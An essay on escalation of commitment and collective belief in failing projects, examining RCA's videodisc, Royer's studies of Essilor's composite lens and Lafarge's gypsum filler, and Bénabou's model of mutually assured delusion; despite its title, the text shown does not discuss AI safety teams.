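# Collective belief in doomed projects, exit champions, and whether AI safety teams can fill the role

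## Project champions, escalation and what makes a project doomed

SelectaVision was a videodisc player that played films from grooved discs the size of LP records. RCA, then one of the large American electronics companies, launched it in 1981, abandoned it in 1984 and lost about $580 million on it. It is an often-told example of escalation of commitment, which means putting more resources into a course of action despite repeated evidence that it is failing.

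In *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill*, the management scholar Isabelle Royer asks why companies can't kill projects that are "clearly doomed", and describes RCA's videodisc player as an example. RCA had a prototype in 1970, when some experts already thought the phonograph-like technology was obsolete. By 1977, video recorders were improving and all of RCA's competitors had abandoned videodisc research. RCA carried on, and even after a tepid response to the launch, it developed new models and added production capacity for three more years.

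The claim about competitors, which would make 1977 the obvious time to stop, is wrong. For *The Business of Research*, the historian Margaret Graham (1986) drew on RCA's internal papers and more than forty interviews, most of them conducted before anyone knew how the project would end. She reports that JVC surprised RCA's engineers in 1977 with a simpler disc than their own, that Philips and MCA brought out a laser disc player in December 1978, and that Pioneer had one in the shops for Christmas 1980. Andrew Pollack (1984) reported in *Losses Lead RCA to Cancel Videodisk Player Production* that Pioneer and Philips were still selling laser players the day RCA quit. Graham also counts the $580 million from the launch onward, so development costs are additional.

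A project like this needs a project champion: someone who believes in it early, promotes it and wins others over. RCA's research laboratories played that part in the 1960s. Richard Sonnenfeldt was in charge from 1974, and by late 1976 he was the videodisc's chief advocate inside the company. In his memoir chapter *VIDEODISK*, he recalls calling in the laboratories' whole stock of discs, finding fewer than a dozen among hundreds that would play at all, and warning RCA's president that nobody knew how to make the discs in a real factory. Yet when a new chief executive, Edgar Griffiths, asked his managers in late 1976 whether to close the program, Sonnenfeldt told him that it was in general technically ready for a launch in April 1978. Graham thinks its readiness was still an open question months later. Sonnenfeldt wrote the memoir more than twenty-five years after the events and had a reputation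 to protect, so he may have exaggerated his private warnings. If he did not, he argued for the project despite knowing its problems better than anyone.

Griffiths asked seventeen managers to vote on whether to continue the videodisc program. Eleven wanted to continue, five abstained and one voted to withdraw. Roy Pollack, who spoke for the consumer electronics division, had argued in writing that RCA should discontinue the program and send the technology back to the laboratories. In July 1977 Griffiths did roughly that, and RCA dismantled the pilot plant and moved or laid off the production staff. Researchers call such a step de-escalation. *Making IT Project De-Escalation Happen* (Mähring, Keil and colleagues, 2008) follows earlier work in defining it as reversing the commitment to a failing course of action by either ending the project or redirecting it. But early in 1979 Griffiths announced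 that RCA would rush the videodisc to market, and he gave Pollack the job.

The usual explanations of escalation concern the motives of individuals. One is self-justification, in which people carry on to prove to themselves and others that their first decision was sound. In a role-playing experiment in the 1970s, Barry Staw found that people put the most money into an earlier choice when they were personally responsible for it, though some later experiments under very similar conditions did not find the effect. Another is sunk costs. Money already spent makes quitting feel like a sure loss, which people will gamble to avoid. A third is politics, since a manager whose career would suffer from a cancellation has reason to withhold what he knows. *Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) tested these ideas in a survey of information systems auditors. All of them helped distinguish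 escalating projects from others, but the best predictor was the completion effect, the pull of a goal that seems close, which correctly classified over 70% of the projects in each group. The survey also suggested that 30% to 40% of information systems projects escalate to some degree, though this figure depends on the auditors' own judgment of which projects deserved to continue. Royer instead explains escalation by a conviction of success shared by a whole organization, which she calls collective belief.

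### Doomed on what evidence?

It is easy to call a project doomed once it is dead. Days after RCA's announcement the president of a New York chain of video shops told TIME that the player had been "a dinosaur from the beginning", a remark that Koepp (1984), in *Slipped Disc*, printed without comment. Roy Pollack's own verdict was that RCA had come too late and that five years earlier the same product would have been a huge success. Both men knew the ending. Managers who have to decide do not, so the definition has to work without it: a doomed project is one whose expected value from now on is negative on the evidence available at the time, whatever its outcome. (Expected value is the sum of the possible results, each weighted by its probability.)

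That calculation excludes past spending, because the money is gone whether or not the project continues. A project that is unlikely to succeed isn't necessarily doomed if the payoff would be large and the remaining cost is small. A project that should have been stopped but succeeded through luck still counts as doomed at the time it should have been stopped.

On this definition, the videodisc does not look doomed in 1977. Frost & Sullivan, a well-regarded market research service, had just predicted that disc players would outsell tape recorders from 1981 on. In RCA's own survey, 35% of consumers were interested in a disc player at $300 when the alternative was a $700 Sony recorder, though interest fell below 20% at $500 against $1,000. During the rest of 1977, according to Graham, RCA's engineers raised stylus life from about 50 hours to over 500 and showed that they could make a two-hour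 disc for $2. Anyone who had wanted to stop in 1976 because the discs did not work would have had good evidence but would have been wrong about the discs. Graham thinks the outcome might have been different if RCA had settled on a launch in 1976, and that the product might have survived even as late as 1978.

The signs that mattered came later, from the market. Americans bought about 800,000 video recorders in 1980, compared with a forecast of 500,000. In 1981 RCA shipped 200,000 disc players to dealers, and the public bought about half. Within eighteen months, two thirds of the dealers who had agreed to carry the machine had apparently dropped it. RCA cut the price from $499 to $350 and then to $299, but this raised sales only briefly, while cheap tape rental wiped out the discs' price advantage. The pretax loss was $114 million in the first year and $107 million in the second.

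Thornton Bradshaw, who had become RCA's chairman in 1981, told Salmans (1984), in *RCA Defends Timing of Videodisk Canceling*, that until a few months before the end the warnings were "never strong enough" to show that the product would not eventually work. He had a decision to defend, and his recollection that recorders were selling poorly when he took over is hard to reconcile with the 1980 figures. Disc sales were the one piece of good news he could point to. RCA had expected owners to buy eight discs each, but in the second and third years they bought fifteen to thirty, and the company made money on discs. Even so, given two years of losses above $100 million and a rival product that could also record, there is a strong case that the videodisc was doomed by the end of 1982, but only a weak one that it was already doomed in 1977.

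### Two ways to be wrong

Mähring and colleagues point out that anyone deciding whether to continue a project can make two mistakes, which are stopping one that would have succeeded and continuing to fund one that cannot. Guarding harder against one makes the other more likely. RCA put $132 million into color television, which sold poorly from 1954 to 1960 and kept the company's profits low for most of a decade. A strict rule about stopping after repeated bad news would have ended the project, but by 1965 color was a $3 billion industry and the mainstay of RCA's consumer business. RCA had also been developing a videotape recorder, which it dropped in favor of the disc, and tape went on to win the market. No one knows whether an RCA recorder could have competed with Sony and Matsushita, because a cancelled project produces no sales figures. Failures that ran too long leave much more evidence,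 and the research literature is largely about them, though Keil and colleagues concede that escalation is sometimes warranted.

A small calculation shows how honest people can end up on opposite sides. The numbers are an illustration and come from no real project. Suppose that finishing a project will cost another $20 million and that success would bring in $100 million, while failure brings nothing. Continuing pays if the chance of success, multiplied by the payoff, exceeds the remaining cost:

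p × 100 > 20, that is, p > 20/100 = 0.2.

The project then has three setbacks. Each is three times as likely in a project that will fail as in one that will succeed, and each is independent of the others given the project's fate. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, each setback divides the odds of success by three. An outside observer and a believer both apply the rule correctly. The observer began at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. After three setbacks the odds are 1.5 to 27, or about 5%, and the observer stops. The believer began at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, ends at 19 to 27, or about 41%, and continues.

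| Setbacks so far | Observer, starting at 60% | Believer, starting at 95% | Believer who explains setbacks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 33% | 86% | 94% |
| 2 | 14% | 68% | 93% |
| 3 | 5% | 41% | 92% |
| 4 | 2% | 19% | 90% |

So the believer's refusal to stop after the third setback does not prove irrationality. Any fault lies in the 95% estimate, so it is useful to ask what that estimate was based on. Honest overconfidence also does not last very long, since the believer drops below the threshold at the fourth setback, two setbacks after the observer.

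The believer in the last column has an explanation for each setback (a bad batch, a rushed test, an unreliable supplier) and so treats it as only 1.2 times as likely in a failing project as in a sound one, when the true figure is three. After three setbacks, this believer's estimate is still 92%. It would take twenty-four to bring it under 20%, and a believer who explained every setback away completely would never change the estimate at all. The high starting point adds two setbacks to the number needed, and discounting the evidence adds another twenty.

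The excuses are sometimes right. In July 1977 RCA said it wanted a player that would sell for $400 or less, and in 1981 it launched one at $499. Double-digit inflation in those years probably explains most of the gap, though it could look like a missed target that management excused. An outsider cannot easily tell a sound explanation from a convenient one after the event. It helps a good deal if the believer has said beforehand which results would count against the project.

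The chance of success needed to justify continuing also falls as the remaining cost shrinks. If the team has spent half of the $20 million by the fourth setback, finishing costs another $10 million and is worthwhile at any chance above 10%, so the honest believer who puts the chance at 19% is right to continue. Some of the completion effect that the auditors reported may therefore be sensible, since finishing a project that is nearly done costs little compared with the whole. This also gives champions a constant incentive to understate the remaining cost.

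### Rational by whose standard?

All this assumes that everyone agrees on what the payoff is. In *Rethinking Project Escalation*, Berente, Salge and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed fifteen published cases of large information systems projects and found that managers justified continuing by several different standards. Zulkey (2023) lists these in *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational*, an account of the work for the University of Notre Dame, as cost and return, the wish to innovate or be first, trust in the engineers' ability to deliver, and the rules about who may decide. Berente's example is Denver's airport, which opened in 1995 about a year and a half late at three times its original budget. On cost alone, the city should have reconsidered, but it wanted a next-generation airport and was ready to pay for one. Berente told Zulkey that this kind of escalation is "perfectly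 rational by some logics".

RCA's managers had such reasons in 1976. Stephen Barone, the head of licensing, expected a successful videodisc to bring in $100 million in license fees. He also argued that RCA would earn good licensing income even if the product sold poorly, and that Japanese licensees might not renew other agreements if RCA gave up. If finishing the project brings in $10 million in fees whether or not the product sells, the threshold in the illustration falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Two managers who agree on a 15% chance of success can then disagree about stopping without either being mistaken.

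A project is therefore doomed only with respect to some aim. One that is hopeless as a business can still be worth finishing for the sake of the licensees. That part of Berente's argument seems right, and it means critics of a project should say whose money and which purpose they have in mind. But Berente and colleagues also observe that decision-makers draw on different standards at different stages, and a manager who may change the standard whenever a project fails the last one will never have to call a project doomed. The fair test is the aim people gave when they asked for the money. In 1979 Griffiths told RCA's distributors to expect a business worth $7.5 billion a year by its tenth year, and by that standard the player was doomed well before April 1984.

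## Two failed products at Essilor and Lafarge

Royer's article opens with RCA's videodisc, but her own evidence comes from two French companies: Essilor, the world's largest maker of corrective lenses, and Lafarge, the largest producer of building materials. *Por qué es tan difícil matar un mal proyecto* (Royer, 2003), the Spanish edition of the article, follows one failed product at each company from the first idea to the shutdown.

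### Essilor's composite lens, 1979 to 1990

Since 1974 Essilor had been working on a composite of glass and plastic that was lightweight, resisted breaking and scratching, and reacted to light. In the summer of 1979 a researcher said he could make a lens from it. The head of research ordered a trial lens and had it two days later. He then won approval for further studies, and the chief executive helped choose the managers who would oversee them. Many of these managers had worked together on Varilux, the progressive lens that Essilor invented in 1959, which works like bifocals but has no visible dividing line.

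People almost immediately raised doubts about the lens's cost and durability, since the layers of composite materials often separate. The director of research and manufacturing asked whether the product was viable at all. His colleagues ignored him because, one said, he was "always skeptical" (translated from Spanish, like the other remarks from these interviews). Essilor did no market research at this stage. Its staff extrapolated from sales of the company's other products and forecast sales of about 40 million lenses a year by 1985. In April 1980 the company approved development and set the launch for the end of 1981.

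In September 1980, five months after the forecast, Corning, which supplied the glass, reported more trouble than expected with the breakage test of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Essilor estimated that if this continued, it would sell only 10 million lenses in 1985. Trials in January 1981 revealed more faults, including that the lens tended to break when mounted in a frame. The researchers were confident that they could fix this, and Essilor built the production line and began trial manufacture. It then found that the lens cost twice as much to make as planned, which would make it up to six times as expensive as an ordinary one.

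To keep to its schedule, Essilor also cut a test of the lens's durability from two years to six months. Even if the full test had begun on the day the company approved development, it would have ended in April 1982, several months after the planned launch, so Essilor's choice of launch date had more or less ruled it out. But the launch slipped to June 1982, late enough to fit the full test, which might well have caught the problem with the layers.

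The company's president sent a lens to the French minister of industry, and one researcher put a prototype in his attic so that he could some day show his son how people innovate. But opticians complained about the price and about how hard the lens was to mount, and its layers did separate. Essilor had expected to sell 200,000 lenses by the end of 1982, a forecast limited only by its production capacity, but it sold 20,000.

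"It knocked us out," one participant told Royer, but "we knew that failure was impossible." People justified this confidence by pointing to Varilux, whose early sales had also been slow because wearers found progressive lenses hard to get used to. Essilor had done no early market research for that product either. Anyone who wanted to stop the composite lens after one bad year had to explain why the same rule would not have ended Varilux, the company's most famous invention.

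This argument is better than it looks, because if new kinds of lens usually start slowly, a sales figure of 20,000 is weak evidence of failure. But it compared only the sales and ignored the reasons for them. Wearers got used to progressive lenses, but they would not get used to layers that separate, and a customer who won't pay six times the normal price is unlikely to change their mind six months later. Varilux was also a single case, which Essilor's people remembered because it had succeeded. To judge how reassuring it was, they needed to know how many of the products that started badly had later recovered, and companies rarely retell the stories of those that didn't.

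Some managers also blamed the weak demand on the separating layers, a problem the researchers were about to solve. Royer points out that buyers in general did not know about the defect, so it can hardly have kept many of them away.

A second version of the lens, in 1985, was meant to stop the layers from separating but did not. Sales fell below 15,000 a year. In 1986 a modified composite fixed the separation, but opticians still had trouble mounting the lens, and the company told its researchers to solve that before it would commit to a third version. A year later they had not solved it, but the head of research argued to the executive committee that Essilor should launch anyway because the layers now held. Essilor launched the third version in 1987 and sold 50,000 lenses in 1988. That was one eight-hundredth of the original forecast for 1985, but it was the best year so far, and a believer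 could have called it the start of a recovery.

In the spring of 1989 several retirements and a reorganization brought four new managers into the project. One of them, the head of research, replaced the lens's main champion and finished his own assessment in September. Sales were low, the lens had still not passed the FDA test, and a complete range with a progressive version could double what Essilor had already spent. He advised the company to stop. Top management rejected the advice but ordered a thorough review. The reviewers confirmed that the lens made no money. They also commissioned the kind of market study Essilor had skipped in 1979, which put potential sales at 1.5 million a year even if the researchers solved every quality problem. In September 1990 Essilor stopped the research and decided to end production within a year. The lens had cost it 300 million francs, or more than $50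 million.

The lens was probably not doomed for the whole ten years after Corning's warning. In early 1981 a forecast of 10 million lenses a year would still have justified a lot of trouble. At the end of 1982 the researchers could reasonably hope to fix the layers, and they did so four years later. By 1987 the case for stopping was strong. The American market was closed, the lens was expensive, and a year's work had failed to remove the fault that the company had said must be removed first.

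Even the figure of 1.5 million would not have settled the matter alone. If doubling the bill meant spending about 300 million francs more, ten years of sales at that level would have repaid the money at a profit of 20 francs a lens, ignoring interest:

300 million / (10 × 1.5 million) = 20.

Essilor was making no profit on the lens, though, and it did not know how to cure the remaining faults.

Royer (2002), in *Les procédures décisionnelles et le développement de nouveaux produits*, argues that persuasion and politics dominate the start of product development because people lack the information they need for a rational decision, and that calculation takes over as the information comes in. Essilor fits the first half of this well but the second half badly, because some of the information came in only when somebody asked for it, and Essilor could have asked earlier. The company did not define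 how scratch-resistant the lens had to be until 1990, eight years after the lens went on sale. An early market study might have been wrong, as RCA's surveys about the videodisc were, but it would have given Essilor something better to argue about than an extrapolation from its other products.

### Lafarge's gypsum filler, 1985 to 1992

Lafarge had done research on crystallizing gypsum, a mineral it used in its building materials. Early in 1985 the engineering manager of its gypsum division concluded that the crystals could replace the ground minerals in paper and paint. An internal projection put potential sales at 400 million francs a year. Lafarge usually grew by buying other companies, so this was a chance to show it could build a new business itself.

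The engineering manager began with paper filler, which papermakers add to improve properties such as opacity and texture. He brought in Aussedat Rey, a large paper manufacturer, as a partner. He and his boss, the division's director of operations, then won the support of top management. The new filler was better than existing ones in several ways, and the crystals also looked useful for plastics. But Aussedat Rey's tests showed that the filler tended to clog certain paper machines and was not concentrated enough, which made it expensive to use. The researchers expected to solve both problems. Lafarge decided to develop products for paper, paint and plastics and to launch them in 1990.

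Aussedat Rey made its first trial run with the filler in December 1987. The trial was a technical success, though the papermaker still wanted a more concentrated version. At Lafarge, unofficial estimates of annual sales rose to a billion francs. The company's projections also showed that the paper filler would probably not be profitable by itself. They showed a profit only for a full range of products, and none of the others had left the laboratory.

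To start production in 1990, the director of operations needed money to expand the factory in 1989. When top management considered the request at the end of 1988, it knew that nobody had yet tested the more concentrated filler, so it approved the money on conditions. Before Lafarge paid anything, the team had to verify that the manufacturing process worked in the pilot plant, that the product was of good quality and that customers accepted it. This was a sensible decision because management said in advance what evidence it wanted and committed no money until the team provided it.

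The only person who objected was Lafarge's new manager for mineral fillers, recently hired from a consumer products company. The manager worried about the remaining technical problems, especially after a more concentrated filler did badly in a new test at Aussedat Rey. Colleagues dismissed these doubts, often repeating that the manager had no experience with industrial products. The manager stopped asking questions and eventually resigned.

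Meanwhile Aussedat Rey, the only customer that had tried the product, was losing interest and kept postponing further trials. (It later left the project because the filler cost too much.) Top management nonetheless released the money for the plant after members of the project gave a presentation. One manager told Royer afterward that he had known the decision was probably premature, given the test results, but had said nothing because he was eager to go ahead. Executives admitted to her that they had not kept to their own criteria, which she says were vague enough for the company to have applied them easily.

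The plant opened in September 1990. A few weeks later, at the annual meeting of Lafarge's researchers, the filler's developers and their managers presented it as a successful example of in-house research. The plant was idle at the time. Lafarge had no product ready to make in it and could not find a customer or partner to pay for more trials.

Around then the director of operations left because of ill health, and his counterpart from another division replaced him. The new director set up a task force to find out whether the project was viable. It had little to work with, because Lafarge had not followed up its preliminary market study, even though the product would now probably lack some of the features originally planned. In April 1991 the task force reported that the paper filler would not be profitable by itself, and that getting other products ready for pilot tests would take two years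 and another 30 million francs. The new director recommended ending the project. Most of the team accepted the task force's findings, but many rejected the recommendation.

Top management stopped the filler and let research continue on paper coatings and plastics. This was defensible, because the remaining cost of 30 million francs was modest if anyone still believed in sales of several hundred million a year. Lafarge could also learn more before spending all of it. At the end of 1991, a test of the coating gave mediocre results and little hope of improvement. Early in 1992, the company sold the plant and ended the whole project, after spending 150 million francs, almost $30 million, over seven years.

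The serious mistake was building the plant. Lafarge itself projected that a factory making only paper filler would probably lose money, and no other product was close to ready. Building it made sense only if the other products would soon follow, and the team had no results showing that they would.

### What two failures can show

Royer spent two years on the cases, using interviews and many documents from the time. Her curriculum vitae (iaelyon School of Management, 2020) lists a doctoral thesis on escalation and withdrawal in new product development, defended in Paris in January 1999. Her paper *Stopping-Champions of Failing Projects* won the Academy of Management's 2001 award for the best paper based on a dissertation. If the two cases come from that thesis, as seems likely, she was probably interviewing people in the mid-1990s about decisions that went back as far as 1979.

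She concluded that collective belief explained what had happened, rather than bureaucratic inertia or the champions' wish to justify themselves. The obvious objection is that she chose both projects because they had failed. Many successful products also had fervent backers who ignored bad news, and a study of failures leaves those products out.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose companies start 100 projects, 40 with fervent backers and 60 with lukewarm ones, and the projects end as follows.

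| Outcome | Fervent backers | Lukewarm backers |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 10 | 6 |
| Stopped early | 5 | 50 |
| Failed late and expensively | 25 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 60 |

In this example, projects with fervent backers succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 10% for the others. Yet 25 of the 29 late and expensive failures, or 86%, had fervent backers, because lukewarm people give up before a failure gets expensive. Someone who studies only those failures may wrongly conclude that fervor ruins projects.

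The same numbers are a better fit for Royer's actual claim, that belief keeps failing projects going. Of the 30 unsuccessful projects with fervent backers, 25 ran on to an expensive end, compared with 4 of the 54 with lukewarm backers. A company could be right both to want believers and to worry about what they will do when a project goes wrong. But showing that real projects follow this pattern would require comparing failing projects that had fervent backers with failing projects that did not, and the Essilor and Lafarge cases both had them.

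Royer accepts that a project has to begin with faith, because there is little evidence to justify it at the start. She later took up the missing comparison in the film industry, in a 2009 conference paper called *Same Passion, Different Outcomes*. In *Blockbusters and Fiascoes in the Movie Industry*, Royer notes that research on champions treats persistence as good and associates it with successful innovation, while research on escalation treats it as bad and associates it with rising losses. She offers five propositions to reconcile the two. Whether escalation is an "error" is also open to dispute. In *Escalade de l'engagement et erreur de décision*, Royer (2013) reviews the psychological and economic literature on this question and describes the limits of the tools meant to help people decide rationally in such situations.

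Memory is another weakness of the evidence. Royer concedes that "hindsight is 20/20", and her witnesses had hindsight too. *Leading projects through rock bottom*, a paper from the Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional association, describes the halo effect, the tendency to draw conclusions from a general impression, and observes that people are quick to blame a failing project on poor leadership. Someone who looks back on a lens that lost 300 million francs may remember more blindness than there was. A shared belief is also comfortable to confess to, because it spreads the blame. The manager at Lafarge who kept quiet about the plant says he was eager to go ahead, but a manager who had kept quiet to protect his career might well say the same. Most of Margaret Graham's interviews at RCA do not have this weakness.

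The best reply is that the most damaging facts do not depend on anyone's memory of what they believed. Essilor cut the durability test before the launch and set no standard for scratches during the lens's first eight years on sale. In 1986 it told its researchers that they had to make the lens easier to mount before it would commit to a third version, but it launched that version in 1987 with the problem unsolved. Lafarge set conditions for the plant at the end of 1988 and then built it without meeting them. Documents from the time can settle all of this, and a reader can find fault with each decision without knowing how the product did. In the last two cases, the company also failed to meet a standard it had set itself before the results came in.

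This reply is strong, but it doesn't prove that the projects were doomed. Essilor had also skipped early market research for Varilux, which succeeded. A skipped test shows that people went ahead without information they had thought they needed, but not what the test would have found or why they skipped it. A manager who believed in the lens and a manager who was afraid to report a delay might both have cut the durability test to six months. One has to go back to the interviews to find the motive.

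The Essilor lens and its faults were much the same in September 1989 as in the spring, but a new head of research wanted to stop the project, where his predecessor had wanted to launch. At Lafarge, a new director of operations also reached the opposite conclusion from the old one. These reversals are decent evidence that the old managers' attachment, and not just a shortage of facts, had kept the projects going. But the newcomers arrived late, when the evidence was least favorable, and someone who took over the lens in 1983 might have carried on. Replacing the manager also wasn't enough at Essilor, where top management turned down the successor's advice and took another year to stop. An article from Copenhagen Business School cites Royer for a case in which a company abandoned a costly industrial project only after the project leader retired. If that case is the lens, the summary leaves out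 the rejected advice and the extra year.

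## How a shared belief in success forms and survives bad news

In Royer's account, a collective belief starts with a project champion who feels sure that the project will succeed, often on little more than a hunch. How far the belief spreads depends on the champion's credibility, charisma and contacts inside the company. If the champion's reputation is strong enough, it reaches people who have never met the champion and know little about the project. Two members of Lafarge's filler project admitted to Royer that they couldn't really judge the product's potential. They believed in it because one of its champions had described it as a winner.

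If ten managers each reasonably take the same champion's word, a committee that counts ten supporters has heard only one independent opinion. Each manager will still feel safer on seeing that nine others agree.

People also adopt a belief more easily when they want it to be true, and their reasons can differ. At Essilor, some saw the composite lens as a way to get rid of competitors for good. Others hoped it would save jobs in the lens factories as plastic lenses became more popular. Some senior executives thought a lens made of both glass and plastic might help to unite the company. Essilor was formed by merging Essel, which made glass lenses, and Silor, which made plastic ones, and the two halves still competed with each other. At Lafarge, some people cared about the company's reputation for research and others about moving beyond building materials. Royer compares the shared belief to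 an umbrella over all these hopes.

A belief held for so many reasons is hard to argue against. Showing that the lens won't drive out competitors does not answer a manager who wants to keep a factory open. A manager who cared mainly about jobs also had a reason to continue even while thinking the lens was unlikely to succeed, so some of the support was not really belief in the lens.

Next, the doubters fall silent. The one early critic at each company soon stopped asking questions, so everyone else could assume that nobody disagreed. One Essilor manager told Royer that the lens's poor sales in 1982 had raised doubts, which the manager kept private and soon forgot because the group seemed unanimous. Setbacks made people work harder. Essilor kept making far more lenses than it sold because the project's members saw the lens's failure in the market as a prelude to success. "We didn't dare ask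 ourselves whether we should stop," another manager said about a setback in development, adding that it would have been too hard.

Enthusiasm then affects the evidence. It leads people to set a tight schedule, and they shorten tests to keep to it, as Essilor did with durability. They leave the criteria for success vague or don't set any. An invented example shows what a shortened test does. Suppose that a two-year test catches 90% of bad lenses, while a six-month test catches only 30% of them because most layers hold that long, and that each test wrongly fails 10% of good lenses. Someone who gives the lens a 60% chance of being sound starts at odds of 1.5 to 1. If the lens passes, the odds become

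two-year test: 1.5 × 0.9/0.1 = 13.5, or 93%;

six-month test: 1.5 × 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.9, or 66%.

A believer who thinks the short test is as good as the long one also gets 93%, and may sincerely tell the board that the lens has passed its durability test.

Royer describes a loop. Because the decision-makers believe in the project, they set no clear criteria, so the results are ambiguous. That ambiguity leaves room for wishful thinking, which strengthens their belief. One manager said that by the time Essilor launched the lens, the decision was "implicit" and only the timing was still in question.

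### Groupthink, self-justification and silence

Much of this resembles groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularized with his 1972 study of American policy decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) lists the eight symptoms Janis found in the decisions that ended badly: an illusion of invulnerability, collective rationalization, belief in the group's own morality, stereotyped views of outsiders, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and self-appointed "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. Bénabou adds that later researchers criticized Janis's reading of those episodes. At least four of the eight symptoms appeared at Essilor and Lafarge.

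Janis attributes groupthink to the cohesion of a small group, while Royer emphasizes a shared conviction about one project. In the version of her model that Mähring and colleagues summarize, this conviction produces the groupthink. The same people's other decisions can help distinguish the two explanations, because a group that protects its own harmony should be as uncritical about an acquisition as about a lens. Royer writes that large companies like these two generally have effective controls for acquisitions and other processes, but can easily forget them when a project seems destined for glory. That favors her explanation, though cohesion may well have contributed at Essilor, where some members of the team had been friends for twenty years.

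Groupthink and escalation also differ in time. Staw (1981), whose experiments on personal responsibility began this line of research, accepted that group pressures distort decisions but thought they did not capture the central element of the commitment dilemma. A cabinet can fall into groupthink over a single decision in one afternoon, but escalation takes a series of decisions with bad news in between. An explanation of escalation therefore has to cover why the news didn't change the later decisions.

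Staw's explanation was self-justification, but the evidence for it is mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports only partial support for his 1976 result. Royer rejects the explanation for her two cases, with some reason, because many people who believed in the lens had never had to approve it. The most striking fact in both cases is that new managers wanted to stop projects the old ones had defended. This is consistent with both self-justification and shared belief, because the new managers had neither approved the projects nor shared the belief in them.

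Royer reports that both had also worked at their companies for a long time and had good contacts at several levels. If most of the organization shared the belief, as she says, it is odd that these two began with open minds. Either fewer people held the belief than she thinks, or people outside the project held it so weakly that a few months with the figures could change their minds. A better test would be to give the decision to someone who believes in the project but had no part in approving it. If that person stops the project as readily as a complete outsider would, it probably kept going because the old managers needed to have been right.

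The remaining possibility is that few people believed in the project and each thought the others did. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, analyze why people may enforce norms that go against their own beliefs, so that an organization's norms drift from what its members think. They conclude that such norms are more likely in attractive organizations. On this view, the colleagues who kept reminding Lafarge's critic about inexperience might have shared the critic's doubts.

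| Explanation | Why the project continues | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Collective belief | People across the organization expect success | They risk their own money on it, including people who never had to approve it |
| Groupthink | A close group protects its agreement | The group is just as uncritical about other matters, and people outside it are less confident |
| Self-justification | Those who chose the project need to have been right | A believer who did not choose it is willing to stop |
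| Silence | Doubters think that everyone else believes | Anonymous estimates are much lower than public ones |

The 2008 financial crisis offers better evidence of what people privately believed than Essilor or Lafarge, where nobody collected anonymous estimates, because people's private purchases are on record. Bénabou cites a study by Cheng and colleagues of mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities. These managers were more likely than real estate lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy a house at the peak of the bubble, and slower to sell when prices fell. People who privately expected a crash are unlikely to have done that. Bénabou also cites Enron, whose employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock. They could have sold at nearly any point, but most never did. This is weaker evidence, since many people never look at their pensions.

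The four explanations can also apply to the same person in succession. The Essilor manager who kept quiet about the poor sales doubted the project at first, then came to believe in it because the others in the room were silent or convinced. This is Royer's only such case and it rests on memory, but it is her best evidence that silence produces belief as well as hiding doubt.

### Why one person's denial encourages another's

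Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, models the same subject formally. He asks when one member of a group benefits from ignoring bad news that everybody has received. To isolate this, he leaves out the other usual reasons for going along with a group. Members of the group have no private information that others could learn by watching them, and their work doesn't make their colleagues more productive.

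First, all members receive the same news about their joint project. Each of them either faces it or denies it, which in the model means coming to believe that bad news was good, whether by forgetting it or by explaining it away. Each then decides whether to work on the project. After that they wait for the result, and while they wait they enjoy or dread what they expect. Finally each member receives

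payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others].

A member's effort is 1 if they work and 0 if they don't, and working slightly reduces their payoff. The project's value, θ (theta), is high after good news and low after bad news. In the dangerous case, θ is negative after bad news, so working makes things worse. The share of a member's payoff that depends on their own effort is α (alpha). When α is small, the payoff depends mostly on their colleagues' effort.

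In an invented example that meets Bénabou's conditions, a group receives bad news about its project. The project is worth −30 after bad news and 10 after good news, which had a 90% probability. Working lowers a member's payoff by 0.5, α is 0.1, and each point of expected gain or loss adds 0.2 points of pleasant or unpleasant anticipation.

Suppose first that all the colleagues face the bad news and stop work. A member who also faces it gets 0. A member who denies it carries on alone, loses 0.5 through effort and loses another 0.1 × 30 = 3 when the result comes in, but gains 2 from looking forward to a payoff of 10. The total is −1.5, so facing the news is better.

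Now suppose the colleagues deny the news and keep working. A member who faces it stops working, but still loses 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the colleagues' work and another 0.2 × 27 = 5.4 from anticipating that loss, for a total of −32.4. A member who denies it loses the full 30 and the 0.5, but waits in hope. This hope is weaker than in the first case, because people who habitually deny bad news know they do so and can't fully trust their own good memories. They therefore use the original 90% chance of success, expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, and gain 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 from looking forward to it. The total is −29.3, so denial is better.

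| | Member faces the news | Member denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues face it | 0 | −1.5 |
| Colleagues deny it | −32.4 | −29.3 |

In both rows, denial subtracts 3.5 points for wasted effort and extra losses. It adds 2 points of pleasant anticipation among realists but 6.6 points among deniers, because there it also removes the dread of what colleagues are doing. Each person's refusal to look makes the truth worse for the others and gives them more reason not to look, a pattern Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion".

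Both habits sustain themselves in this example, so two groups with the same people and the same news can end up in different rows. Each member of the denying group is 29.3 points worse off than each member of the realistic one. Denial also lowers the value of good news, from 11.5 for a realist to 10.7 for a denier, because members of a group that would have ignored a warning can't be sure there wasn't one. Both outcomes are possible when the weight on anticipation is between about 0.11 and 0.35. Denial can't last below that range, nor realism above it.

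The result reverses if the project is still worth some effort after bad news. A losing sports team does better if everyone keeps trying, so a teammate's false hope improves a player's prospects and makes it easier for that player to face the score. Bénabou calls this group morale and considers it valuable. The same optimism can therefore help a company in its early days and endanger it once a failure could do serious damage.

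In a hierarchy, the workers' attitude depends on the manager's far more than the reverse, because a manager who ignores bad news can put the workers out of a job, while a worker's misplaced optimism does the manager little harm. That fits Royer's observation that belief in these projects often reached the top of the company. Bénabou also explains why people punish whoever brings bad news. Once they have put in their effort, hearing the truth only takes away their hope, so they may refuse to listen even if a rule protecting critics from the start would have left them all better off.

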